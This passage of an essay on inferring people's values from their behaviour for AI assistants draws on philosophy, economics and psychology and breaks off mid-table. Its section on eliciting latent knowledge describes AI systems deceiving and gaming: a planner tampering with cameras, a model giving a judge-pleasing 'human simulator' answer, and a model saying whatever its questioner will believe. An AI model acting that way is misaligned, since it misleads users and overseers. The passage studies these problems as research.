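| A friend | She likes it, though she talks about cutting down | 0.3 |
| A therapist | She eats it to calm down after work | 0.6 |
| A critic | She has no self-control | 0.8 |

An assistant that has to order either cake or salad should order cake if the probability is below one half. The woman and her friend would have it order cake, and the therapist and the critic would have it order salad. Averaging the four voices equally gives 0.475, so the assistant orders cake. If the engineer instead weights the voices by how much text each kind of writer produces, and the shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in the order of the table, the average is 0.58 and the assistant orders salad, even though nothing about the woman has changed.

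The woman knows how the cake tastes to her, her friend has seen her on other evenings, and the therapist has met many people like her. If they disagreed only about facts, an engineer could combine what they know. But the woman and the therapist might agree that she comes home tense, eats cake and feels better, and still disagree about whether she wants to feel better that way.

### What is so, or what a writer would say

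Even after choosing a voice, an engineer may not know what kind of answer the model is giving. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model's internal state may include the fact that the cameras no longer work, but the predicted footage doesn't show it. The problem is to get the model to report that fact.

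*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the distinction between a "direct translator", which faithfully reports what the model represents internally, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

The same distinction applies to motives. Suppose a model is given the woman's diary, and she buys cake only on days when her sister has phoned. The model accurately predicts tomorrow's purchase from whether the sister calls. But when it is asked why the woman buys cake, its answer is that she has a sweet tooth, because a columnist would write that. The explanation leaves out the phone calls, which the prediction relies on. An engineer could detect this by asking the model what would happen if the sister stopped calling. If the model predicts that the woman would stop buying cake, the sweet tooth explanation was a simulated answer.

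Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training on feedback about behavior cannot guarantee honest answers. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one given the agent's own beliefs. In one example, developers use a human engineer's labels to train an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both predictions match every label in training, and they differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

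Their theorem is about robustly capable agents, which act optimally by the standard they are trained on, however circumstances change. If training treats all such agents as equally good, and the evaluator is perfect in training but would err in some situation outside it, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern. Every robustly capable agent then simulates the evaluator, because repeating the evaluator's mistakes earns more reward than avoiding them.

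The result about learnable mistakes matters more for motives, because people who rate explanations of behavior rarely know the real motive and their errors probably follow patterns. But the theorem covers only training that depends on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest that methods for inspecting a model's internals might provide better feedback.

A preference for simple or fast programs may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on this problem, considers cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the model's internal state. One proposal was to reward more varied answers, on the theory that a simulator's answers would be too uniform. But a simulator can vary its answers by using the model's internal state as a random seed to pick among explanations a person would find possible. It might then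 explain Monday's cake by boredom and Tuesday's by habit without reporting anything about the woman.

Asking the model whether it is sincere is no better. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. The model says yes when asked whether it is now completely honest. When the questioner asks for a superintelligent insight, it delights them by replying that their outgroup causes all problems.

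An engineer who reads the model's internal states instead of its answers still has to choose a voice. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers how a model might represent what two personas, Alice and Bob, each know. The model might represent each persona's knowledge only when that persona is present in the text, or it might represent both all the time. If a model always represents both the friend's and the critic's readings of the cake, the engineer finds both and has to pick one. If it represents only the speaker's reading, the choice of prompt determines which reading the engineer finds. For factual questions, the engineer can check which persona is usually right, but there is no known answer to check against for whether the cake was a lapse.

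*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality so that, when deployed, it can give the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. This seems promising where a better evaluator is one who sees more, such as hidden flaws in code. It is less clear what an ideal evaluator of the woman's dinners would be, since the columnists could see everything and still disagree.

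There may be no fact for the model to report. Armstrong has said that dividing a person into a planner and a reward function is a stance we choose to take, not a natural fact about the world. On that view, a sincere answer about whether the cake was a mistake may only be an accurate simulation of the right judges, and the engineer must again choose which judges to simulate. Friedl and colleagues set this kind of difficulty aside by assuming that the developers and the agent share the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's model of the world.

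### Cases that nobody has written about

A language model produces an answer whether or not anyone has written about the case. For example, a man who lets software write the letters to his oldest friend resembles a busy executive who dictates the gist to a secretary, and most people would say that the executive keeps in touch. He also resembles someone who sends the same printed card to everybody every December, which suggests that the friendship is fading. These comparisons support opposite conclusions, so somebody has to decide which resemblance counts. An engineer could instead have the model decline to answer when the old cases conflict, but would then have to decide how much conflict justifies declining.

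Text can also lack information about an individual. Nobody has written about this woman's evenings, so the model relies on what people have written about others like her. Those could be other dieters, other people who live alone or other people with demanding sisters, and each group suggests a different motive.

Sincere and simulated answers are also hardest to tell apart in cases like these. When behavior is familiar, the truth and what a writer would say are mostly the same, so checking a model's answers against human judgment can't show which of the two they reflect. The two may differ when behavior is unfamiliar, but then there is little human judgment to check against.

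### How little remains to be chosen

Defenders of Armstrong's proposal can accept all of this and reply that little is left to choose. Armstrong says that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, although others almost as bad would then take their place. He also says that the division into preferences and errors is simple only for someone who already has a human understanding of minds. A language model has absorbed much of that understanding, so an engineer has only a few options to choose from.

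If a reward function only grades 100 dishes on a ten-point scale, there are $10^{100}$ such functions. Picking one takes about 332 bits of information, whereas picking one of eight readings that a sensible person might offer takes three.

Now suppose the engineer gives the model a plain instruction: "Assume that she mostly acts on what she wants, but sometimes gives in to temptation and regrets it." Six explanations fit the thirty cakes equally well.

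| Explanation | After the instruction |
|---|---|
| She likes cake | Remains |
| She prefers salad, and does the opposite of what she wants in everything | Excluded |
| She is indifferent to everything | Excluded |
| She wanted everything she ever did, including dropping the plate | Excluded |
| She wants to diet and gives in every evening | Remains |
| She likes cake and regrets it only because other people disapprove | Remains |

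One sentence has ruled out every degenerate explanation, which thirty thousand evenings of observation could not do. Suppose we then learn that on most mornings she says she wishes she had eaten salad. That counts against the simple explanation that she likes cake, but the other two remaining explanations both predict it. To separate them, the engineer must decide whether regret counts if it comes from other people's disapproval. Another sentence would settle that: "Count only regret that she would feel if nobody knew." This sentence is easy to write, but columnists will disagree about whether it is right.

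Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, give some evidence that short descriptions can convey a lot about a person's values. They described individuals' values in a few lines of ordinary language and found that these profiles kept over 70 percent of the useful information in examples of the person's own judgments. But they were predicting people's judgments, not deciding which of those judgments were mistakes.

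I think this reply succeeds against the claim that language models make the problem no easier. The missing assumption is short, as *Normative assumptions need not be complex* predicted. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much depends on them. In the cake example, the last bit decides between cake and salad, so an assistant that gets it wrong will make the wrong choice every evening.

### Letting behavior make the choice

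An engineer might get those last few bits from behavior by estimating a person's preferences and errors together. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried this on AI agents in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Agents are convenient subjects because a researcher can tell them what to value and then compare the estimates with those instructions.

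The agents played three games against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In a public goods game, contributing lowers the contributor's own earnings but raises the total. In a collective-risk dilemma, players who contribute too little between them may lose part of what they kept. In a common-pool dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The researchers described preferences by four weights in a utility function:

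$$U = \frac{w_1\,(X + s\,(Y - X)) - w_2\,|X - Y| + w_3\,E}{10}$$

Here $X$ is the agent's money, $Y$ is the partner's money and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is $w_1$, and $s$ is the share of that weight given to the partner's money. The weight on avoiding unequal payoffs is $w_2$, and the weight on the environment is $w_3$. Five more parameters describe how choices depart from maximizing $U$: the β of noisy rationality, the discounting of later rounds, how often the agent looks only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat or avoid its last action, and a rate of random lapses.

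Abels and colleagues gave three language models 23 different sets of priorities. The estimated weights correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Estimating preferences and errors together also predicted new choices better than assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly. So with a reasonable list of possible errors, researchers can infer broad priorities from behavior.

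The exact weights were less dependable. For agents told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The agents may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the game or the model of errors may have failed to reveal what they valued. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a low contribution could come from little concern for the partner, short-sighted planning or discounting, and that these explanations trade off against each other. They write that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making."

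They had also made several assumptions before seeing any choices. They required β and the weights on money and the environment to be zero or more, which rules out the mirror image. They made the sizes of the main weights add up to one, because larger weights would otherwise be indistinguishable from greater precision. Their starting probabilities favored agents that plan ahead and maximize utility. These assumptions are all sensible, but a different set could have divided the same choices differently.

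The choice of voice also arises within the study. Standard tests of preferences suggested that agents with no instructions about what to value weighed their partner's money about equally with their own. In the games, they seemed to give it almost no weight. The gap persisted in final rounds, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning alone does not explain it. A researcher who wants one set of preferences for these agents has to decide whether to trust the tests or the games.

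### When the choice does not matter

Some disagreements between readings of what a person values never affect a decision. In the common-pool dilemma, taking less from the stock can protect both the environment and the player's own earnings, so a selfish player and an environmentalist may act alike. An assistant managing the stock for either of them can do a good job without knowing which one it is serving.

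This is more common when the assistant has a third option that loses little reward. Suppose that the assistant can ask the woman what she wants tonight, that the interruption reduces her reward by 0.25, and that she is sincere and knows what she wants, so her answer settles the question. If $q$ is the probability that she prefers salad, ordering cake loses $q$ on average and ordering salad loses $1-q$. The assistant should then order cake when $q$ is below 0.25, order salad when it is above 0.75, and ask in between. The two ways of averaging the voices gave 0.475 and 0.58, which led to different dinners before but now both lead the assistant to ask. The woman's own voice, at 0.2, still leads it to order cake, and the critic's, at 0.8, still leads it to order salad.

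This reply works best when the engineer knows the list of decisions in advance. Readings that agree on today's decisions can differ on later ones, as they do when Friedl and colleagues' code-judging agent meets harder code. If somebody offers enough money to empty the common pool, the selfish player sells and the environmentalist refuses. An assistant that had never needed to tell the two apart would have no basis for deciding whether to accept the offer.

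### Why people manage

People face the same regress. A bystander who shouts at the bus driver to wait assumes that the running man wants to catch the bus, and can't justify this without making further assumptions. A defender can say that if unjustified assumptions are good enough for bystanders, they should be good enough for a machine that has learned them.

Cooperation is weak evidence that the assumptions are true, though the defender is right that nobody needs an endless chain of justifications before acting. A family can get along for years while wrongly believing that an aunt loves cooking for everyone. The Americans and Indians in Miller's study presumably cooperated well enough within their own groups, although the two groups explained the same behavior differently.

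People also have protections that a model's user may lack. The running man can wave the bus on. A friend who misjudges the woman spoils one dinner, but a model may make the same mistake about everyone in her position. She also has some say in who interprets her, because she chose her friends and can change therapists. An assistant could similarly let her choose the interpreter it consults, but its designers would then be assuming that this choice deserves more trust than her choice of dinner.

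## The view that scientific psychology should overrule common sense

The woman's friend, her therapist and her critic disagree about why she eats cake, but they all explain it by what she wants, what she believes and where she went wrong. A third view is that this shared theory is a bad one, because folk psychology is old and mostly untested. A language model that has learned it has also learned its errors, including writers' biases about other people's motives. On this view, engineers who want to know how people get from values to actions should look to experiments instead.

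### A theory that has hardly changed since Sophocles

The most radical argument for this view comes from philosophy. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that folk psychology is an empirical theory, with laws that people apply without stating them. One of these laws is that if someone wants a result, believes an action would bring it about and is able to take that action, they will take it, "barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies". An empirical theory can turn out to be false, as did the common-sense belief that the heavens turn around the earth every day.

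Churchland conceded that ordinary people explain and predict one another remarkably well, but he argued that folk psychology sheds almost no light on mental illness, sleep, memory, or how infants learn before they have language. He thought its history also counted against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity, but now restrict such explanations to humans and the higher animals. Even there, in his view, we do hardly better than Sophocles did. He suspected that much of the theory's apparent success came from applying it selectively and forcing behavior to fit. He expected neuroscience to eventually replace the theory, including its concepts of belief and desire.

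Much of this is irrelevant to an assistant that orders dinner, which doesn't need to know why people sleep. The law about wanting and doing has a more relevant weakness. All the mistakes fall under the clause that begins with "barring", and folk psychology has no precise account of when these exceptions occur or how large they are. An observer needs that information to infer the woman's values from her dinners.

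Churchland's argument, if fully accepted, also removes the question this report asks. If there are no desires, nobody can find out whether someone desires cake. Churchland thought people could still study how they ought to live, but DeLancey quotes him in the lecture notes *Churchland's elminativism* as saying that our normative concerns would have to be "reconstituted at a more revealing level of understanding". Nobody has done this yet, so most people who want psychology to overrule common sense keep the idea of preferences and replace only the folk account of how preferences lead to choices.

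### Four identical pairs of stockings

Experiments on how people explain their own behavior give the moderate position better support. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe one that they ran in a shop, presented as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

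Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would be a plausible cause, rather than by observing their own minds. Better quality is a more plausible reason to pick a pair of stockings than its position on the right. In another of their experiments, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but most students who had read them thought the passages had increased it. Students who had not read them predicted almost the same effect. Because the two groups gave such similar answers, the readers' accounts probably came from a theory that nonreaders share.

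This is a problem for the view that language models already supply the missing assumptions, because that view relies on the enormous number of people who have written about motives. Agreement among a thousand diarists is much weaker evidence if they all applied the same theory than if each observed their own reasons. The training text includes psychology papers as well as diaries, so a model may have learned about the stockings study. But an engineer then has to decide that the psychologist's explanation should get more weight than the shopper's.

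The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong about themselves. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics later reanalyzed a related experiment and found that its participants did have some access to their own reasoning. The stocking experiment also casts doubt only on the shoppers' accounts of how they chose. They presumably wanted good stockings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise.

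Nisbett and Wilson also admit that their own professional theories were no more accurate than the participants' explanations. Most of the influences they expected to matter didn't, and many they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. A controlled comparison exposed these errors, so the results favor measuring how people decide over trusting any theory of it, including a psychologist's.

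### How to subtract an error

The constructive proposal has three steps. Psychologists measure how people decide, including the errors they make. An observer records what a particular person does, then works out which values, passed through that decision process, would have produced the behavior. In the notation of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, experiments supply the planner $p$, observation supplies the policy $\pi$, and the observer solves $p(R) = \pi$ for the reward function $R$.

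In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that clicks and purchases are more like sonar pulses than like a view through a window, even though they seem easy to read. A submarine commander has no window, only the time that each pulse of sound takes to return. Converting those times into distances requires knowing how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound.

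They imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he compromises by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how fast they disappear and orders large bags, then more of them. It accurately predicts what he eats, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. More data of the same kind would only make the pantry better at predicting and supplying what he eats.

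Kleinberg and colleagues report an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, the Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. But users valued both groups' posts about equally when researchers asked them. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These comparisons suggest that hasty clicking produced the bias and that the Feed learned it as a preference.

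To subtract an error, an observer also needs to know its size. Kleinberg and colleagues point to economists' models of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Someone may prefer \$5 today to \$10 tomorrow, but also prefer \$10 next Sunday to \$5 the day before. A standard model values an option as

$$V = u_0 + b\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \cdots)$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit $t$ days from now, $\delta$ is ordinary patience, and $b$ is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. (Economists call it β, which already has another meaning here.) Take $\delta = 1$ and treat each dollar as equally valuable. Preferring \$5 today then implies that $5 > 10b$, so $b$ is less than 0.5. Both weekend payments are in the future, so $b$ shrinks them equally and the larger one wins.

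Suppose the woman's $b$ is 0.4, cake gives her 4 units of pleasure tonight but takes away 6 tomorrow, and salad is worth zero. At dinner, cake is worth $4 - 0.4 \times 6 = 1.6$, so she eats it. When she orders next week's food in advance, cake is worth $0.4 \times (4 - 6) = -0.8$, so she leaves it out. An economist sets $b$ to 1 to remove the error. Cake is then worth −2, and the assistant should order salad.

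In economics, critics of the general approach call it preference purification. Traditional welfare economics judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which requires those preferences to be consistent. But as Thoma (2020) explains in a discussion of the economist Robert Sugden's work, people regularly violate the axioms of rational choice, and their choices change with features of the context that don't seem relevant. Many behavioral economists respond by treating the violations as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

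For most decisions, nobody has a model as precise as the one for present bias. Kleinberg and colleagues write that most of the necessary mathematical models don't exist, and that there is no method for fitting them to individuals with machine learning. They think partial success would still be useful. A pantry that stocked fruit as usual but could not determine why its owner ate Doritos would be an improvement.

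### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a far more general model of how people choose. They collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote them out in ordinary language. One transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant played each time and how many points they got. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, by training it further on these transcripts. They trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the wording of the instructions.

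Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, specialized psychological models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. These scores are equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64, 57 and 56 percent. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments for which they had such a model. It also did better than the specialized model when a familiar task was changed to be about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and better than Llama on logical reasoning problems, a type they had excluded from its training.

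Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what its success implies. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but disputes the model's contribution to theory. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, consider Centaur a significant step in prediction but not yet a reliable stand-in for human participants. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that interpreting such a model's performance requires carefully examining its training data.

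Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside its usual tasks. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which shows the same time as an analog one but works differently inside. If Centaur doesn't reach its predictions as people reach their choices, researchers can't look inside it to separate people's errors from their aims, as subtraction requires.

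Researchers can still use Centaur to build a model that they can read. In an example from Binz and colleagues, participants saw ratings of two products by four experts, some more reliable than others, and said which product they preferred. The researchers gave these choices to a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model didn't. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two shortcuts. The revised model predicted choices about as well as Centaur and was easy to understand.

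### What a perfect predictor leaves open

The model of the product choices describes part of a planner, as the constructive proposal requires, but it doesn't show whether the participants made mistakes. Someone who counts positive ratings instead of weighing each expert's reliability may be choosing badly, or may have reasonably decided that the decision isn't worth more effort, and both interpretations predict the same choices.

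In another of Centaur's sample transcripts, a participant chooses 3 certain points over an 80 percent chance of 4, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. As with the Allais paradox, a model can learn to predict this choice without representing whether it is an error. Unlike the woman at dinner, participants in experiments are often given a goal, such as earning as many points as possible. Researchers can then count departures from that goal as errors, which hides the difficulty.

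Better prediction alone cannot show what people value. Even if Centaur's successors predicted every choice anyone would make in any situation, they would be in the same position as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the policy π perfectly but still cannot infer the reward function from it.

The cake calculation has the same problem, even though it uses an explicit model of the error. The economist assumed that the woman is right when she orders in advance and wrong at dinner. Someone could assume the opposite, that she really does care only 0.4 times as much about tomorrow as about tonight, so cake is worth $4 - 2.4 = 1.6$ to her. She is then wrong when she orders in advance, because she can't vividly imagine the pleasure and counts only 0.4 of it. That gives $1.6 - 2.4 = -0.8$, as before. The formula and every prediction are the same, but now the assistant should order cake.

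Kleinberg and colleagues settle such cases by defining preferences, in a note to their paper, as what people would choose "if they chose more deliberately and consciously". They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their definition is a normative assumption, and a reasonable one for the Facebook Feed. But it isn't always right, since they also cite evidence that in familiar, predictable situations people's automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones. For example, a chess master's first idea may be better than the move she chooses after deliberating.

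### Whether anything is left after the subtraction

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to subtracting errors at all. They argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences as they become choices. They consider this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic. Habit, attention and mood may be how people come to have preferences in the first place, in which case removing their influence does not uncover a better set.

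If an economist corrects for shoppers' pull toward the right-hand side, no true preference among the four pairs of stockings remains, because the pairs are identical. If the pairs differed slightly, the correction might reveal a real preference, or it might leave one that depends on the lighting. Correcting for the lighting might then leave one that depends on the shopper's mood. Only an experiment could show whether repeated corrections eventually leave a stable preference, and psychologists have no general result showing that they do.

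One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would be coherent without claiming that some hidden part of the person already has them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't tell the economist which coherent preferences to choose. The woman would be equally consistent whether she gave up cake at dinner or started ordering it in advance.

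A more modest reply is that some errors can be corrected without appealing to a purified self. Suppose the woman is allergic to walnuts and orders a carrot cake without knowing it contains them. She already wants to avoid an allergic reaction and would say so if anyone asked. The assistant can correct the error by keeping her desires the same, replacing one false belief with a true one, and working out what she would then order. It can also check its answer by telling her about the walnuts. The same method works when she taps the wrong item on a menu or forgets that she has already eaten.

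This correction assumes that people do what they believe will get them what they want, which is the law Churchland offered as an example of folk psychology. Common sense already describes such mistakes well, and psychology is needed mainly to estimate how often they happen. Present bias is different because it need not involve a false belief. The woman may know exactly how she will feel tomorrow and eat the cake anyway. Telling her more about the cake won't show whether her preference at dinner or her preference a week earlier is the right one. Some researchers would let her decide that herself, after she has thought it over.

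## The view that people should be modeled as they would endorse

If the woman is to decide which of her preferences counts, an observer has to give special weight to her opinion about how to interpret her. Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a 2021 series of posts on how machines might learn human values, argues more generally that several models of a person can fit the facts equally well, and that the choice among them should depend on how the person wants to be modeled. An engineer choosing among the voices of the woman, her friend, her therapist and her critic should therefore find out whom she would want as her interpreter.

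### No true values to find

Steiner started from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. For example, trainers who gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought up from the pool taught them to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces. People who worry about AI often apply the law to learned values, as Soares did in his objection to Barnett. They argue that if $V$ is what a person truly values, a machine that optimizes hard for anything slightly different will do great harm, so it must learn $V$ almost exactly.

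Steiner came to think that $V$ doesn't exist. A person is a physical system, and anyone who attributes values to it has to decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend those values to new circumstances. He compares a statement about someone's values to the ideal gas law, which predicts the behavior of gases well under ordinary conditions but isn't a fundamental law. *The AI is the model* adds that there is also no single correct level of abstraction at which to look for desires.

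For example, "I like dancing" belongs to a model in which a day is made up of activities such as dancing or taking the bus, while "I like the taste of sugar" belongs to a model in which a day is made up of sensations that last a few seconds. Both models are useful, but we can't use either to work out how much sugar an evening's dancing is worth. Yet Steiner is sure that he shouldn't stay at home forever eating sugar, and he wants anyone who models him to know that.

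We can't choose a model of people by accuracy alone. The most detailed description of a person is a physical one, and an observer using it might conclude that people want to obey the laws of physics. *The artificial intentional stance* proposes that machines instead think about people as we ordinarily do, in terms of their desires and abilities. This view therefore keeps the folk psychology that Churchland wanted to abolish, on the grounds that people want others to understand them in those terms.

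One commenter objected that the posts show only that true values would be hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner answered that his main target was the assumption that people have a utility function that a machine can be graded against. The commenter's logic is stronger, but an observer who cannot identify $V$ must choose a model whether or not $V$ exists. Another critic argued that if there were no fact about what people want, there would be no fact about whether a machine serves them. The dolphin example suggests an answer, because nearly every reasonable model of the trainers includes a wish for a clean pool, and the shredded trash was a failure under each of those models.

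### Where the models come apart

Suppose that a machine has ten models of a person's tastes and is considering a strange meal. Nine of them rate it 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model is true and all are equally likely, the expected rating is

$$\frac{9 \times 2 + 1000}{10} = 101.8$$

and the machine should order the meal in preference to a dinner that all ten models rate at 9. Steiner, whose example this is, thinks it should not. He would give more weight to the low ratings, or mark an option down when the models disagree about it. He adds that such caution would make no sense if one of the models were true, because averaging would then be correct. This goes too far, since someone who believed in true values could also refuse the meal, on the grounds that a rating of 1,000 probably reflects a defect in the model.

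In situations further from ordinary life, models of a person may disagree so much that it's unclear whether the person has a preference at all. One of Steiner's examples is a procedure that destroys someone's brain to copy the mind onto a computer. Similar people might disagree about whether this would be good for them, and the same person might answer differently after reading the same books in another order. Steiner thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down in such situations, and that this is itself bad. He doesn't think a clever enough machine could find a perfect world among them, and he wants a machine to recognize them in advance and avoid them.

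A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if machines are inventing new technologies. The advice to stay on familiar ground works for the man who lets software write to his oldest friend, because he can still write the letters himself, but it doesn't help someone whose options are all new.

### Preferences about being modeled

Steiner uses the term meta-preferences for people's preferences about how others infer and describe their preferences. Meta-preferences cover which desires a person endorses, how to settle conflicts between desires, and which habits an observer should class as bias or addiction.

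Philosophers have discussed a closely related idea for decades. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, used desires about desires to explain what makes a will free. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire, and a second-order volition as a desire for a certain desire to be the one that produces action. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires wins. The two may take the drug equally often, but only the unwilling addict objects to his own behavior.

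Meta-preferences in this sense are broader because they include wishes about what an observer does. A smoker with no wish to change might still object if his insurer described him as an addict.

Meta-preferences are also hard to define. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner lists several possible meanings of "the smoker wants to quit". The smoker might take a pill to stop smoking if offered one. He might have certain feelings about smoking and talk about it in certain ways. Or, if he were training a very capable AI, he might edit its code so that it didn't count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner sees a pattern across these meanings but no essence that they all share. If a smoker complained about the habit for twenty years but refused the pill, an observer would have to decide whether the complaints or the refusal mattered more.

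Passing remarks are a poor basis for that decision, so this view needs a stricter standard. That standard is reflective endorsement, which means that a person accepts an attribution after considering the relevant facts and arguments without pressure. The condition about pressure comes from work on autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by motives that are one's own and not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Notes to a later version of the entry add that endorsement doesn't count if the circumstances effectively prevent reflection. An attribution that passes this test can still be false, because people can be wrong about themselves even after careful thought.

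The procedure is circular, because a program already needs a model of the woman to learn how she wants others to model her. Steiner grants this and considers it acceptable. A program could start with a rough model, use it to work out how she wants to be modeled, revise it, and repeat until the model stops changing.

The result may depend on the starting point. Suppose a woman says every morning that her evening self is weak and nobody should listen to it, and every evening that her morning self is a scold. A program that starts by trusting what she says in the morning learns to discount what she says in the evening, which confirms its starting model, while one that starts by trusting the evening becomes just as settled on the opposite model. Steiner acknowledges that the starting point matters. Even the decision to learn the values of human beings rather than those of evolution must come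 before any learning.

So Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to his proposal. The normative assumption is now in the starting model and in the rule that the model should be revised to fit people's wishes about how they are interpreted. But people can correct much of what the engineer assumed. If the woman tells the program that relies on evidence from her mornings that birthdays are an exception, it can learn the exception without anyone rewriting its code.

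Steiner also lists practical problems he has not solved, including how to turn a meta-preference into a change in the way a machine learns. He thought language models were good at stating meta-preferences, but that it would be hard to make one revise its picture of a person to match a written description. Someone can tell a chatbot to treat late-night purchases as lapses and get a reply that uses the word "lapse". To find out whether the instruction changed more than the wording, they would have to check whether the chatbot's recommendations changed too.

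### "As judged by themselves"

A similar standard has caused a long argument about nudges. A nudge steers people toward an option without taking the others away, as when an employer enrolls its staff in a pension plan and lets them leave. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), the easy cases involve people whose preferences are already clear. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, and he is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Other people know they lack self-control. Joan drinks more than she would like, and cuts down after her university tells students that four in five of them drink twice a month or less. Sunstein describes Joan as both a doer, who has the drink, and a planner, who has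 preferences about her preferences and whom the nudge helps.

Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 percent said they did. Sugden replies that this is a very low bar, since it counts any issue, however small, and that a question beginning "Many people believe" is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locks a gambler's account for a fixed period, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week. This is better evidence that those gamblers wanted help, since pressing the button shuts them out of their accounts. It probably undercounts the people who want help, because the same weakness that keeps someone betting may keep them from pressing the button.

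### A man who works every weekend

A man says he values time with his family, but he works every weekend. According to the account that best predicts his behavior, he seeks status and talks about his family because that is what decent people do. He says he is failing at what matters to him because he can't refuse a request and always underestimates how long the work will take.

Suppose he worked on all fifty weekends observed, and the probability of his working on each one was 0.95 under the status account and 0.85 under his own. The record then favors the status account by $(0.95/0.85)^{50}$, or about 260 to 1. But as with the cake, we can't tell from the record what he wants, because it would fit equally well with an account on which he values his family but has a 95 percent chance of failing to act on that each weekend.

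An assistant that manages his mail and calendar would act very differently on the two accounts.

| What happens | If he seeks status | If he is failing at what matters to him |
|---|---|---|
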